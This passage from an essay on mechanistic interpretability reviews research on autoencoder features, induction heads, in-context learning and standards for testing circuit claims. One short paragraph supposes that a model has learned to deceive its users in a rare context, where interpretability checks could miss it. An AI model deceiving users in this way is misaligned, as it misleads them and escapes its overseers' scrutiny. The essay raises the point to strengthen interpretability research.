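Another problem with convergence between runs is that it depends on how researchers divide a network into parts. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders on the same language model, using the same text in the same order, so that the two in each pair differed only in their random starting weights. They then paired each feature in one autoencoder with a feature in the other to maximize average similarity. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder directions and matching by decoder directions gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases.

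The two autoencoders for Pythia-160M shared 42 percent of about 32,000 features. For Llama 3 8B, a larger model, they shared 30 percent of about 131,000. Even with nine autoencoders for Pythia-160M, about 35 percent of the features in any one appeared in none of the others. Some of the unshared features were easy to interpret. One run produced a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, while the feature paired with it in the other run responded to fragments of words, often in foreign languages.

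The language model was identical both times, and so was the constraint from its training, so the disagreement comes entirely from the autoencoders. A feature's absence from the second autoencoder is no evidence that the model lacks it, and its presence in the first is little evidence that the model uses it as a unit. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating such features as a useful way to divide up a model's activations, not as a list of the features it "truly" uses. The percentages depend on the method, since an older type of autoencoder gave more overlap.

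The least frequently active features tended to be the ones that no other run found, though other runs did find some rare features and miss some common ones. A convergence test is therefore likely to miss many of the same components as a test based on average loss, and researchers should not treat negative results from both as independent evidence.

### Mechanisms that a network does not reuse

Merullo and colleagues found that GPT-2 medium uses mostly the same heads to pick out names and colours, but a network need not reuse components like this. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) propose that ordinary training towards a fixed objective tends to split one concept into several disconnected mechanisms, each for its own contexts, and to tangle these with mechanisms for other things. They call this a fractured entangled representation.

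Kumar and colleagues' main evidence comes from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing their favourites from sets of 15. Each picture was the output of a small neural network that took a pixel's position and returned its colour. One line of breeding led to a picture of a skull. Kumar and colleagues trained a network of the same design, starting from random weights, to reproduce the skull by gradient descent.

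The two networks draw practically the same picture, but their neurons compute very different patterns. In the bred network, individual neurons compute symmetrical patterns from an early layer, and changing one weight may alter something recognisable, such as the height of the mouth. In the trained network, the two sides of the skull do not match until the output layer, and changing any single weight only distorts the picture. Kumar and colleagues infer that the trained network computes the two halves separately.

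If they are right, requiring reuse would be a mistake. Suppose one mechanism draws the left eye and another draws the right. Removing either would leave the picture missing an eye, so training would tend to keep both, even though each does only one job. A researcher who required reuse would wrongly conclude that neither mechanism has a role.

How far this applies to language models is unclear. The trained network was trained to match a single picture and gained nothing from being able to draw others, whereas the bred network descended from networks that drew many different pictures. A language model is trained to predict text on countless subjects, which rewards general mechanisms more. Kumar and colleagues give a suggestive example from GPT-3, a 2020 model. It added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers correctly in three trials out of three, but gave the total of 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese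 as 10 every time. Separate mechanisms for counting objects and animals would explain this, but so would one mechanism that receives a worse signal from some words than from others. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that such lapses are harder to find in newer models, but argue that fractures could remain even when the answers are correct.

Duplication also makes the loss less informative. This matters because most defenders of the constraint view could rely on the loss and treat reuse as additional evidence. If ten mechanisms divide the work of the rarely used component described earlier, each one lowers the loss by 2 nats on 1 token in 100,000. The mean helpfulness of each falls to 0.00002 nats, and the number of tokens needed to detect it rises from 290,000 to about 25 million.

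### Importance without a job description

Even a perfect measurement of the loss would not determine which operation a component performs. In the Pythia models, the last step of the indirect-object task involves two kinds of head. Tigges and colleagues found that Name Movers raise the logit of the right name, while copy suppression heads lower the logit of the wrong one. Ablating either kind weakens the model's preference for the right name. In the two-token example, either adding 1 to A's logit or subtracting 1 from B's gives A a probability of 0.731, so the loss, its slope and its curvature are the same for both operations.

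The same operation can also help in one model and hurt in another, as with the Negative Name Movers in GPT-2 medium and GPT-2 small. Whether such a head helps on this task is therefore weak evidence of how it works.

Tigges and colleagues dealt with this by using two criteria. They counted a head as part of the circuit only if ablating it weakened the model's preference for the right name and the head also passed a test for a specific behaviour, such as copying. Their evidence that the algorithm stayed the same therefore rests on activity as well as importance. Ablations alone would have shown that the list of important heads changed, but not that a new head had taken over an old one's function.

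Measuring the loss on many kinds of text can narrow down what a component might do. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues inferred from a head's sensitivity on computer code that it had specialised in patterns common there. But such measurements show which text a component matters for, and several operations could matter for the same text. Similarly, knowing that only *Donkey Kong* needed a particular transistor did not reveal the electrical operation it performed. Under the selected-effect account, researchers still have to find out which effect training selected.

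### Effects that training did not select

Some effects matter to people even though training did not select for them. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often very slightly, so that a model gets it wrong. Olah and colleagues mention a hypothesis that interference weights are one cause of adversarial examples, but do not test it.

An attacker could exploit unwanted connections that have little effect on ordinary images. Suppose 40 features in an image classifier each have an unwanted connection of strength 0.05 to the panda feature, which normally has an activation of 1 when a panda is present. If each of the 40 is active on 2 percent of images, an average image activates 0.8 of them and adds 0.04 to the panda feature, too little to matter. An attacker who finds a way to activate all 40 adds 2, which is twice the normal signal. Such an image would almost never appear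 in training, so the connections would barely affect the loss and gradient descent would do little to remove them.

On the constraint view, these connections have no role. This is a sensible use of the word, since nobody would say their job is to make the classifier label images as pandas when they contain none. But anyone trying to defend the classifier needs to know about these connections, so the view can be correct about roles and still be a poor guide to what a safety researcher should examine.

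Olah and colleagues think the answer depends on what the researcher wants to achieve. For alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, they tentatively suggest that researchers might set interference weights aside and study only the real ones. They say this suggestion needs serious scrutiny and that they are not fully convinced of it. They also consider the weaker claim that interference matters much less for alignment than the real weights do. They think the answer may determine whether anyone can analyse the mechanisms of a whole model rather than explain its outputs one at a time.

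The suggestion has some merit, because a model that pursued an unwanted goal consistently across many situations would need connections that work well together, and interference is essentially noise. The argument is weaker where a single bad output could do serious harm, because noise alone can produce one.

The suggestion also works only if researchers can tell the two kinds of weight apart. Measured on 100,000 tokens, the component that saves 2 nats on 1 token in 10,000 has a mean helpfulness only about 1.2 standard errors above zero, so it looks much like interference. If the model had learned to deceive its users in that rare context, a researcher who discarded every weight with no clear benefit might discard the mechanism they were looking for.

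## Induction heads judged by both kinds of evidence

An induction head is an attention head that continues a pattern from earlier in the text. If a story has mentioned "Mrs Dursley", the head makes the model more likely to predict "Dursley" the next time "Mrs" appears. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) proposed that such heads might produce most of a language model's in-context learning, its ability to improve its predictions by using the text in front of it. The activity-based and constraint-based evidence that researchers have since collected supports the description of what these heads do much better than it supports the claim that they produce most in-context learning.

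### Matching and copying

Suppose the text so far is "red fox ran past red", with each word a single token. Two heads in different layers cooperate to predict "fox":

1. At "fox", a previous-token head attends to the first "red" and adds to the activations at "fox" the information that "red" came before it.
2. At the second "red", the induction head compares its query with the keys at earlier positions. The best match is "fox", the position now marked as following "red".
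3. The induction head attends to "fox" and copies it, which raises the logit of "fox" as the next token.

The earlier head is necessary because attention depends only on what the activations at two positions contain, and the activations at "fox" contain no information about "red" until another head adds it. An ordinary model with one layer therefore cannot form induction heads. The rule works for any pair of tokens, even a pair that never occurred in training. GPT-2 also seems to form induction heads in a second way, in which an earlier head finds the previous "red" and passes on its position, and the induction head attends to the position after it.

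Researchers detect these heads by repeating a sequence of random tokens, so that knowledge of language cannot help. The prefix-matching score is

average attention from each token in the second copy to the token that followed it in the first copy.

If a head gives those tokens 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 of its attention at three positions, its prefix-matching score is the average, 0.8. A separate copying score, from −1 to 1, measures how far the head's output favours the token it attends to. Olsson and colleagues count a head as an induction head only if it both matches prefixes and copies. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports prefix-matching scores from 0.869 to 0.978 in eight small open models, where a random head would score about 0.011.

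A head that passes both tests may also do other things. In a model with 13 billion weights, Olsson and colleagues found one that also matches words between English, French and German sentences. It had a prefix-matching score of 0.85 but a copying score of only 0.20. Ablating such a head would remove both its copying and its role in translation.

Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research tested the description of the operation more directly, in a comment that Olsson and colleagues published with their paper. He replaced the attention patterns of heads in a two-layer model with idealised ones and measured how much of the increase in loss from ablation this prevented. A previous-token head that attended only to the previous token kept 99 percent of its benefit. An induction head that followed the simple matching rule kept about 65 percent, and allowing it to match two tokens in a row recovered another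 10 percent. The experiment provides both kinds of evidence because it imposes the proposed operation and measures the loss. It also shows that the simple rule is incomplete, since about a quarter of the induction head's benefit is unexplained even with two-token matching.

### What ablation shows

To measure in-context learning, Olsson and colleagues subtracted a model's loss on the 500th token of a text from its loss on the 50th. A larger difference means that the model gains more from the additional text. In small models made only of attention layers, they ablated heads one at a time and found that almost all of this difference came from induction heads. They did not run ablations on their largest models, and they graded their evidence accordingly:

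| Claim about in-context learning | Small models, attention only | Small models with layers of neurons | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads contribute some of it | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| Induction heads contribute most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

The score can rise even when the model gets worse, so it does not measure helpfulness. Ablating most of the *other* heads increased it, apparently because damaging a model's ordinary predictions leaves more for copying to improve. For example, if an ablation raises the loss on the 50th token by 0.3 nats and on the 500th by 0.2, the score rises by 0.1.

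Other researchers have since ablated induction heads in larger models, using tasks that reward continuing patterns. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), removing all the induction heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights to chance performance on synthetic sequences. A model with 3 billion weights stayed above chance but did much worse than before. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect.

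Removing only one head gives less uniform results. *Reading Without a Reader* compares ablating each model's top induction head with ablating 24 random heads. On a synthetic copying task, ablating the induction head did significantly more damage in OPT-125M, Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, but the difference was weak or not significant in the GPT-2 models. Self-repair might explain the weak results, though the experiment did not test for it. Ablating the layer of neurons beside the head did comparable or greater damage, so the head does not do the task alone.

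These experiments show that the heads contribute to continuing patterns. Because all the tasks involve continuing patterns, the results do not show whether other kinds of in-context learning depend on the heads.

### The abrupt change early in training

Olsson and colleagues also followed 34 models through training. In every model with more than one layer, induction heads appeared abruptly, roughly between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training. During the same period, the difference between the losses on the 50th and 500th tokens rose from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4, then stayed nearly constant. The total loss also fell more steeply for a while, leaving a visible bump in its curve. One-layer models showed none of these changes.

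The constraint-based evidence for induction heads takes several forms. The heads recur in models of different sizes, appear as the loss improves, and persist. The local learning coefficient also separated them from other heads in a two-layer model. Biderman and colleagues cite research on the heads' abrupt formation as an example of the work on training they want to see more of.

Individual predictions changed as expected from copying. In the opening of a Harry Potter novel, the models became much better at completing "Dursleys" when the name appeared again. They became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

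The heads and in-context learning might have appeared together only because the models learned at that point to combine heads in different layers, which made induction heads possible along with other useful mechanisms. To test the connection, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that a head could match on the previous token without help from an earlier layer. A head's key at position j became

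new key at j = s × (key at j) + (1 − s) × (key at j − 1),

where s is a number between 0 and 1 that each head learns. With s near 0, the position of "fox" presents the key of "red", so a single head can carry out induction. One-layer models with this change did acquire in-context learning, and two-layer models acquired it earlier than usual.

The experiment moved both events together, but the change lets a head use the previous token for any purpose, not just induction. Olsson and colleagues conclude that induction heads are the minimal mechanism for a large improvement in in-context learning, but caution that larger models may use additional mechanisms or switch to different ones later in training.

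### Heads that matter more for few-shot learning

In-context learning also commonly means learning a task from a few examples in the prompt. Given "hot: cold, big: small, up:", a model should answer "down", a word it cannot copy from the prompt. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) tested whether this few-shot learning depends on induction heads in 12 models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 families, with 70 million to 7 billion weights.

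They compared induction heads with function vector heads, whose outputs represent the task that the examples demonstrate. To find function vector heads, they averaged each head's output over many prompts for one task, such as giving a word's opposite. They then inserted this average into prompts whose answers they had shuffled, so that the examples no longer demonstrated the task. A head's function vector score is how much the insertion helps the model give the right answer.

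The two groups are mostly distinct. In seven of the 12 models, the top 2 percent of heads by each score had no members in common, and in the others the overlap was 5 to 15 percent. Even so, in most models the heads at the top of one ranking stood at about the 90th to 95th percentile of the other. Ablating a large number of induction heads therefore removes some function vector heads too. To separate the effects, Yin and Steinhardt ablated each group while sparing the top 2 percent of the other, removing between 1 and 20 percent of all heads:

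| Heads ablated | Few-shot accuracy on 19 tasks | Difference between losses on the 50th and 500th tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Induction heads, sparing the top function vector heads | Above 1 billion weights, falls about as much as with random heads | Above 345 million weights, affected more than by the other ablation |
| Function vector heads, sparing the top induction heads | Falls substantially, with a wider gap in larger models | Affected less, though the gap narrows in larger models |

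In the smallest model, ablating induction heads and ablating function-vector heads had similar effects on few-shot accuracy, so the results do not overturn what Olsson and colleagues found in small models with their own measure. They do show that a component can be the main source of in-context learning by one measure and contribute little by the other. Earlier ablations that seemed to show that induction heads were essential for few-shot learning had probably removed heads that were also function-vector heads, and ablating such a head cannot show which role mattered. Ablating heads that scored high only for function vectors still reduced accuracy a great deal, while ablating heads that scored high only for induction did not.

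Training checkpoints show a connection between induction heads and function vector heads that is not visible in the finished models. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000 (about 2 billion tokens), and function vector heads appeared at around step 16,000 (about 34 billion tokens). Many of the heads that became function vector heads first had high induction scores, which fell as their function vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt found no head that changed in the opposite direction.

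They suggest that induction may be a simpler mechanism that training later converts into a better one. Alternatively, the heads may end up performing both operations, with lower induction scores because their attention is more spread out. The first idea does not explain all function vector heads, since some never had high induction scores. And if function vectors worked by combining induction with something else, the heads with low induction scores should matter less than they do.

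### In-context learning that fades

In-context learning that emerges during training may later disappear. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer attention-only model on images of handwritten characters. Each input had two characters with their labels, followed by a third character for the model to label. The third always belonged to the same class as one of the first two, and each class kept the same label throughout training.

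Suppose X always has the label 24 and Y always has 25, and the input is X, 24, Y, 25, X. The model can find the matching character in the input and copy the label beside it, which is in-context learning by induction. Or it can use a memorized link between X and 24 and check that 24 is among the labels in the input. To distinguish the two strategies, Singh and colleagues swapped the labels in test inputs. Given X, 25, Y, 24, X, a model that copies from the context outputs 25, while one that relies on the memorized link outputs 24.

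The model first relied mainly on copying from the context. Copying and memory coexisted between about 3 million and 20 million training inputs, after which the model relied mainly on memory. But the second-layer heads, the usual induction heads, hardly changed and kept attending to a label and copying it to the output. The first-layer heads switched from attending to the previous token to attending to the current one. When Singh and colleagues put the second-layer weights from the end of training into earlier checkpoints, in-context learning still rose and fell in the same way, except for a short period at the start.

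A researcher who tested only the second-layer heads would find that they perform the same copying operation before and after the transition, and that the model depends on it both times. Neither kind of evidence from those heads alone would show that they had become part of a different strategy. "Copies the label it attends to" describes each head accurately throughout, but "performs in-context learning" does not.

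The shared heads also complicate the account of why in-context learning appeared. When Singh and colleagues randomised the labels between inputs, so that only copying from the context could work, the model struggled to learn at all. It learned quickly once they gave it second-layer weights from the end of an ordinary run. Weights from a run in which only the memory strategy worked were also enough, if taken between about 10 million and 32 million inputs into training. So the pressure to remember labels helped build heads that in-context learning needed.

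A simple mathematical model with two mechanisms reproduced the rise and fall of in-context learning. The mechanisms share two parts, and each also needs one part of its own. The one that stands for in-context learning has a smaller part to learn, so it forms faster, but its best possible loss is slightly higher. Keeping both unshared parts incurs a penalty, so the slower mechanism eventually displaces the faster one. This suggested that in-context learning would last if it were no worse than memory in the long run. It did last, including in a 12-layer model, when the matching character in the input was the identical image instead of another example of the same class.

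These are artificial tasks, and fading is not inevitable in language models. In the Pythia models, few-shot accuracy kept increasing gradually throughout training.

### Why induction heads form

Ablations of a finished model do not show why induction heads form. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that they also do not show that the heads' formation caused a capability to develop. To answer either question, researchers have to change the training conditions.

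A calculation shows which conditions should matter. Suppose a token has a probability of 0.1, and an induction head adds 2 to its logit because it followed the current token earlier in the text. Its probability rises to 0.451. If the token does come next, the loss falls by 1.506 nats, and if another token comes next, the loss rises by 0.494. Copying therefore pays if the earlier continuation recurs more than

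0.494 / (1.506 + 0.494) = 24.7 percent of the time.

The total benefit also depends on how often such repetitions occur. In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) varied the frequency and reliability of repeated token pairs in the data. They found that both strongly affect whether induction heads form, with a fairly clear boundary between data that produce them and data that do not. Batch size and context length predict when the heads form, regardless of model size. Wang and Murfet (2026) reported a similar degree of control. They could speed up, delay or prevent the formation of induction heads in a 3-million-parameter model by giving some tokens more weight in the loss.

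In a still simpler setting, *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) reduces the training of a minimal model to 19 quantities. Three of them form an induction head, and their growth drives the fall in loss. Training only those three produced almost the same course of learning. This is good evidence that induction heads form because copying repeated pairs lowers the loss, but it doesn't establish whether they form because they support in-context learning more broadly.

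Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested the connection by removing the reward for copying. They trained two models, each with a billion weights, on the same text. For one model, they excluded from the loss every token that a model could predict by completing a pair of tokens that appeared earlier. These made up 31.7 percent of all tokens. They compared the models on 34 few-shot tasks that require producing an answer rather than copying one, such as naming a country's capital.

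| Measure at the end of training | Ordinary model | Model without the reward for copying |
|---|---|---|
| Heads whose prefix-matching score ever passed 0.8 (of 128) | 12 | 1 |
| Few-shot accuracy | 20.6% | 19.5% |
| Few-shot accuracy when no example contains the right answer | 15.1% | 22.1% |

The second model's accuracy at repeating random sequences was 66 percent lower than the ordinary model's. A control run that ignored the same number of tokens at random still copied almost perfectly after 5,000 steps, so having less to learn from does not alone explain the loss of copying. Yet few-shot learning developed at about the same time in both models, though the second showed no abrupt change. Some tasks have so few possible answers that the right one often appears among the examples, where a model can copy it. When the right answer did not appear there, the ordinary model did worse than the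 second, probably because it kept copying wrong answers.

Şahin and colleagues also re-examined the difference between the losses on the 50th and 500th tokens, counting only tokens that copying could not predict. The ordinary model no longer showed a sudden improvement. The coincidence that Olsson and colleagues observed therefore seems to arise largely because copying dominates this measure of in-context learning.

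This is strong evidence against the idea that many induction heads must suddenly form before few-shot learning can develop. It does not exclude a smaller contribution from induction heads, because some prefix matching survived, including one head where it was strong. Function vector heads still developed without the reward for copying, which is evidence against the idea that induction must come first. But the main runs stopped at 19,900 steps, soon after function vector heads become noticeable in the Pythia models, so they cover only the beginning of that development. Accuracy was also low in both models, and the main comparison used one random seed, although two further seeds and a larger pair of models gave similar results.

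An induction head's attention, its outputs, ablation and the effect of repetition in the training data all support the claim that the head copies what followed an earlier match. In small attention-only models, induction heads are the main source of in-context learning, when this is measured by how much the model benefits from a longer text. The evidence is against them being the main source of few-shot learning in larger models. To show that the heads formed because they support in-context learning, researchers would have to find a benefit beyond copying that strengthened them during training, and then show that fewer of them form when only that benefit is missing.

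## Which evidence each kind of claim needs

On the mixed view, activity and constraint are evidence for different claims about a component. A single verdict on "the function of induction heads" would leave out either their copying or the evidence that few-shot learning in large models depends mostly on other heads. A researcher should first decide which claim to make, and then look for the evidence it needs.

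On this view, the counterexamples on both sides are persuasive because each involves using an accurate measurement to support a claim it does not test. The "utions" weight shows why we cannot infer a benefit just from finding an operation, and a component that helps on one token in 10,000 shows why we cannot infer uselessness just from a small change in average loss.

The mixed view accepts the objection that Kellis and colleagues had not said what their evidence was for, though it may otherwise sound like their compromise over DNA. Different kinds of evidence don't combine to support one conclusion. A researcher who knows that a neuron has a well-tested label and recurs in other models still doesn't know whether it affects the output.

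*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) makes a similar diagnosis: a method can succeed in one setting and fail in deployment because its evidence bears on a different question from the one the claim implies. The paper uses Judea Pearl's causal hierarchy, which separates claims about what occurs together, what would happen under an intervention, and what would have happened in a given case if something had been different. The hierarchy can also cover constraint, as long as one notices what the intervention changes. A researcher can show that a head contributes to an answer by changing the head, but has to change the training to show why the head exists.

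### Principles from neuroscience

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, come nearest to stating the mixed view for neural networks. They don't discuss activity and constraint by name, so the resemblance has to be inferred from their principles. Each principle identifies a gap between an observation and a conclusion that researchers tend to draw from it. Measurement choices affect all of the principles, since changing the corrupted prompt can change the results of patching. Hu, Jiang and colleagues also advise treating the choice of unit as a hypothesis. In the prefrontal cortex, for example, researchers could still read the details of a task from many neurons together after excluding the individually selective ones.

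A brain or a network can contain information without using it. Researchers can decode the category of a seen object from activity across much of the human visual system, but only some of this activity predicts how people categorise the object. Language models also encode grammatical properties that their task does not require. To show that a system uses the information, a researcher has to remove or change it and see whether later computations change as expected.

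An intervention may show that a component matters without showing what it does. Silencing one region of a zebra finch's brain immediately disrupts its song, but if researchers destroy the region permanently, the bird recovers. The sudden silencing disturbs downstream circuits, so the loss of song is weak evidence of what the region does. Hu and colleagues see a parallel in the self-repair of neural networks. They recommend stating in advance what operation the component is proposed to perform and deriving predictions from it, including which later quantities should change and which should stay the same.

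Knowing what each part does doesn't show how the parts depend on one another. While a mouse waits to move, neurons on both sides of its motor cortex hold a signal that predicts the movement. When researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity soon returned to the expected pattern, but when they silenced both, the activity did not recover before the wait ended. Each side can therefore maintain the signal and restore it in the other, which recordings from either side alone would not have shown.

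The last principle is to look for what stays the same across conditions and revise the choice of unit accordingly. Hu and colleagues cite the finding that the algorithm for the indirect-object task persisted even as the heads carrying it out changed. They also cite 2026 work in which separately trained autoencoders found different features but much the same subspaces, or groups of directions.

None of these principles requires a history of selection. Invariance comes closest, because recurrence across training runs is also evidence of constraint. But Hu and colleagues use invariance to find the right level of description, not to explain why training produced the mechanism. A network with hand-written weights could meet most of their standards. The mixed view needs a further standard for claims about why a component exists.

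### What an explanation must rule out

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, define the field by the explanations its researchers seek. These explanations must be about the network itself rather than the software around it, refer to things that exist in the network, trace the steps from cause to effect, and be falsifiable, meaning that an observation could prove them wrong.

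An explanation has explanatory faithfulness if the intermediate values it predicts match the network's own at every layer, not only at the output. Checking those values can therefore falsify an explanation that predicts the right output. For example, two proposed algorithms for a network that adds three numbers agree on the output, so one of them can be refuted only by checking the intermediate sum.

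Ayonrinde and Jaburi also adopt three criteria from the philosopher Harding for saying that activations represent a property, such as the text being in French. The activations must carry that information, removing it must make the model worse at a relevant task, and patching it into a run on English text must make the model more likely to treat that text as French. The second criterion includes a little of the constraint view, because it requires the model to perform worse, not just produce a different output.

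Explanations by purpose, such as that the heart is for pumping blood, have been excluded because they do not describe a causal chain. But the selected-effect account was meant to replace purposes with causal chains. The claim that an attention head exists because copying lowered the loss does cite causes, though they occurred during training and not in the finished network. Researchers can test such claims, which is a good reason to include them in the field.

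### Statistical tests of circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned three common expectations about circuits into tests:

- Equivalence: the circuit should do the task as well as the whole model, so each should outscore the other on about half of the prompts. The null hypothesis is that the circuit's share of wins lies within 0.1 of one half.
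- Independence: with the circuit removed, the rest of the model should retain nothing relevant to the task. The null hypothesis is that its scores are statistically independent of the full model's.
- Minimality: the circuit should contain no spare connections. The researchers add random paths to the circuit and treat the connections in them as useless. The null hypothesis is that removing a real connection changes the score more than removing one of these does, at least 90 percent of the time.

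They applied the tests to two small transformers compiled from short programs and to four circuits that other researchers had found in trained models.

| Circuit | Share of prompts on which it beats the model | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled programs | (same outputs) | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction, in a two-layer model | 0.03 | Fail | Pass | Pass |
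| Indirect object, in GPT-2 small | 0.24 | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Choosing a later year, in GPT-2 small | 0.07 | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Argument names in Python documentation, in a four-layer model | 0.10 | Fail | Fail | Pass |

The last passing result is doubtful because the main results list the Python circuit as minimal, but according to an appendix, fewer than half of its connections mattered more than the random connections.

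Passing is also weaker evidence than it sounds. In all three tests, the null hypothesis is that the circuit is ideal, so a circuit passes unless the data show otherwise, and small experiments often have too little data to do that. Suppose the indirect-object circuit had won on two of ten prompts. If its true share of wins were 0.6, the most the null hypothesis allows, a result at least that far from one half would occur with probability 0.18, so the circuit would have passed. With 24 wins in 100 prompts, the probability is below 0.001, and the circuit fails. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how often their equivalence and independence tests miss a real difference.

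The researchers also compared each circuit with random ones, which is an easier test to pass. The indirect-object circuit matched the model better than random circuits containing 90 percent of the model's connections. Removing any of the four circuits did more damage than removing random connections from outside it. So these circuits are far from arbitrary, even though the researchers could delete about 20 percent of the connections in the indirect-object circuit, and about half of those in the later-year circuit, with little effect on faithfulness.

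### Scores that depend on the ablation

The 87 percent faithfulness that Wang and colleagues reported for the indirect-object circuit depends partly on their choice to replace activations with averages and to ablate whole heads at particular positions in the sentence. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) repeated the measurement with other reasonable choices. Ablating individual connections instead of whole heads raised the score, to a median well over 100 percent at the specified positions. Using activations from another prompt instead of averages lowered the score, as did ablating at every position.

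The share of the model's logit difference that a circuit recovers also depends on whether the averaging is done before or after the division. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 2.5/2.5, or 100 percent. Averaging the two prompts' percentages, 75 and 200, gives 137.5 percent. Wang and colleagues divided the averages, which gives the lower figure on their data too. Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies and found that no two used exactly the same method.

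A compiled model whose program is fully known suggests that no single correct circuit lies behind these scores. The model calculates the proportion of characters so far that are the letter x. One of its connections carries only the position of each character, which is the same for every input. Setting that connection to zero makes the model fail, so by that test it belongs to the circuit, but replacing its activation with the one from another input changes nothing, so by that test it does not. Miller and colleagues conclude that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. For the indirect-object sentences, zero ablation tests for everything that leads the model to output Mary, including whatever makes it output a name at all, while mean ablation tests only for what makes it choose Mary over John.

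A claim that a component contributes to a behaviour is therefore incomplete until the researcher says what the behaviour is compared with. Miller and colleagues see this as a reason to be precise. Two different comparisons can both have correct answers, so their results do not show that circuits are illusions.

### Separate scores for helping and matching

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, found that researchers had used the word "faithfulness" for two different goals. Some wanted the components that improve performance on a task, and others wanted every component with an effect on it, good or bad. Within a single task, this is the distinction between helpfulness and effectiveness. The benchmark therefore gives each method two scores, both based on

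f = (circuit's score − score with everything ablated) / (model's score − score with everything ablated).

The performance score is the area under f as the circuit grows from a tiny part of the model to all of it, and higher is better. The distance score is the area between f and 1, and zero is best. Suppose the full model scores 3, the fully ablated model scores 0, and the circuit scores 4.5 because it leaves out heads that lower the right answer's logit. Then f is 4.5/3 = 1.5, which improves the performance score but worsens the distance score.

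For the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, one of the best methods has a performance score of 1.85 and a distance score of 0.03. These scores must come from different series of circuits. The performance score is the average of f, and the distance score is the average distance of f from 1, so a series with a performance score of 1.85 has a distance score of at least 0.85. The circuit that best explains the model's success on a task therefore differs from the one that best reproduces its behaviour, even when the same method finds both.

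Random circuits had distance scores of 0.68 to 0.75 across the benchmark's models and tasks, and the best method in each case scored between 0.00 and 0.18. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports further gains from a competition on the same benchmark. One team noticed that some connections appeared to help on one sample of prompts and hurt on another from the same task. Filtering out these connections was part of the method that gave some of the strongest distance scores.

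The other half of the benchmark uses interchange interventions to test whether part of a model holds a particular variable. For example, adding 17 and 25 requires carrying a 1, but adding 30 and 47 does not. If a group of features holds the carried digit, copying their activations from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 42 to 32. Mueller and colleagues found at best weak evidence of such features. In Gemma 2, a small Google model, the results were at chance, and in Llama 3.1 8B the best method predicted 65 percent of the outcomes at the best layer. The models may not use a carried digit, or they may store it in a form that these methods cannot find.

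Other variables, such as the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question, were easier to locate. The most successful method searches for directions that behave as the proposed variable should. Features from sparse autoencoders did no better than single neurons. For this half of the benchmark, Mueller and colleagues kept only examples that the model answered correctly. The results therefore do not show what the same features do when the model is wrong, and a claim about the loss would need that evidence.

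### Newer standards

Several 2026 papers set narrower requirements. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) examined ten papers and found that none had a section on the assumptions needed for its evidence to single out one causal explanation. The papers tended to offer a good faithfulness or ablation score instead. A second check of 30 papers found the same pattern, though the counts depended on the coding rules.

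*What Would Falsify It?* (2026) recommends comparing a component with others of the same kind in the same layer, because some components matter for producing any fluent text and will therefore seem important for whatever behaviour a researcher measures. In the paper's own data, a ratio that had seemed to show an effect concentrated in a few components fell from 2.85 to 1.28 after a change in scoring, and one random component then reproduced 104 percent of the full effect.

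*Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) argues that a claim about what an attention head means needs matched interventions, even when the head affects behaviour, carries readable information and has a reversible ablation. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, assesses the evidence for each claim separately rather than giving each paper a single grade. In one illustration, a feature has a correct label and changes the output as expected, but the claim about it must still be weakened because the effect does not run through a pathway the unmodified model uses.

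### Five claims and their tests

The table below combines these standards with the earlier evidence about training. It does not appear in this form in any of the cited works.

| Claim about a component | Minimum evidence | Null model | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| It responds to X | X predicts its activation on new inputs, over the full range of its activations and against near misses | The same test with the labels shuffled, plus an untrained network if the claim is that it learned the response | It responds equally to near misses, or the pattern fails on a different dataset |
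| It computes X | Its inputs determine its output as X requires, and swapping its activation has the predicted effect where rival operations predict something else | The same search for a match in untrained networks | A rival operation predicts the swaps better, or the effect needs a pathway that is normally dormant |
| It contributes to behaviour B | Ablating or patching it changes B, with the comparison stated and possible backups held fixed | Components of the same kind in the same layer | The effect is no larger than theirs, even with backups held fixed |
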